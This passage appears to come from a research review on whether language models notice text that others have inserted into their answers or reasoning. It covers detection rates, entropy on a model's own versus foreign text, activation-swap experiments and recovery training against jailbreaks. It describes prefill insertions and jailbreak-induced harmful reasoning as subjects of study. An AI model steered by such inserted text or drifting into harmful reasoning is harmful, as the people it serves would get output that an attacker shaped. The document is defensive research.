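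Detection rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's interface didn't let the researchers write into Opus 4.5's real thinking, so they put an imitation thinking block in its visible answer. When the model could reason before replying to the question about tampering, it detected about 95% of these insertions. But 97% of its explanations for those detections cited an unusual format or structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. The high rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would notice foreign text in its real thinking.

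Models also rarely point out replaced text unprompted. In another experiment, the team replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did.

Warning Opus 4.5 in advance about possible insertions raised its resistance to them by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also told the model not to let foreign text steer it, so the gain may reflect that instruction as much as better detection. In one condition, the warned model abandoned its own answers 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning.

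### Recognition without a report

Models may react to foreign text even when they don't report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions:

H = −Σ P(token) · log P(token)

Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and every answer was then fed to every model. Each model was least uncertain on its own text. Overall, according to the paper, a model's uncertainty on its own text was a quarter to a third of its uncertainty on other text. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A base model without chat training didn't show it.

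Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. Altering a Llama 70B model's activations to represent the latest token as more surprising made its next prediction less certain. Openings the model didn't write contain more tokens that it wouldn't have chosen, so they should have a similar effect.

The Llama model could also report insertions when asked, apparently by comparing the answer with what it had intended to write. In one test, the user asked the model to think of a food, and the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that someone had inserted the opening. When the researchers replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that asked about haggis, these reports almost disappeared, although the answer was the same.

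They repeated this with five topics on which the model reliably detected short insertions. Before the swap, the model's probability for the verdict that the text was inserted ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. Removing the part of the change related to surprise and uncertainty made no difference, so the model's report seems to rely on a different mechanism from the automatic change in confidence.

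G. and Lindsey suggest that this sensitivity could become a defence against inserted text. It would have to change what the model does, though, because greater uncertainty alone doesn't make a model refuse.

### Why detection would not stop a model's own drift

When a jailbreak prompt leads a model into harmful reasoning, the model writes all of that reasoning itself. A defence based on detecting foreign text would therefore miss these cases even if it worked perfectly. Asking the model whether it wrote the text wouldn't help, because the correct answer is yes. Checking how improbable the text is under the model wouldn't help either, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own text.

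RECAP's training prefixes come from another model, so the model being trained might learn only to distrust unfamiliar text. Its gains on jailbreaks with no inserted text show that it usually teaches more than that. But Self-ReSET has larger gains on the same kind of test, so some of what RECAP teaches may apply only to text the model didn't write.

To find out, researchers could give a recovery-trained model the same harmful reasoning twice, once in its own words and once in another model's style. If it recovered only from the second version, it would be reacting to the style. The closest published equivalent is Wang and colleagues' rewriting experiment, in which style made no consistent difference to resistance. But that experiment used harmless preferences and models without this kind of recovery training, and the training itself might teach a model to treat style as a cue.
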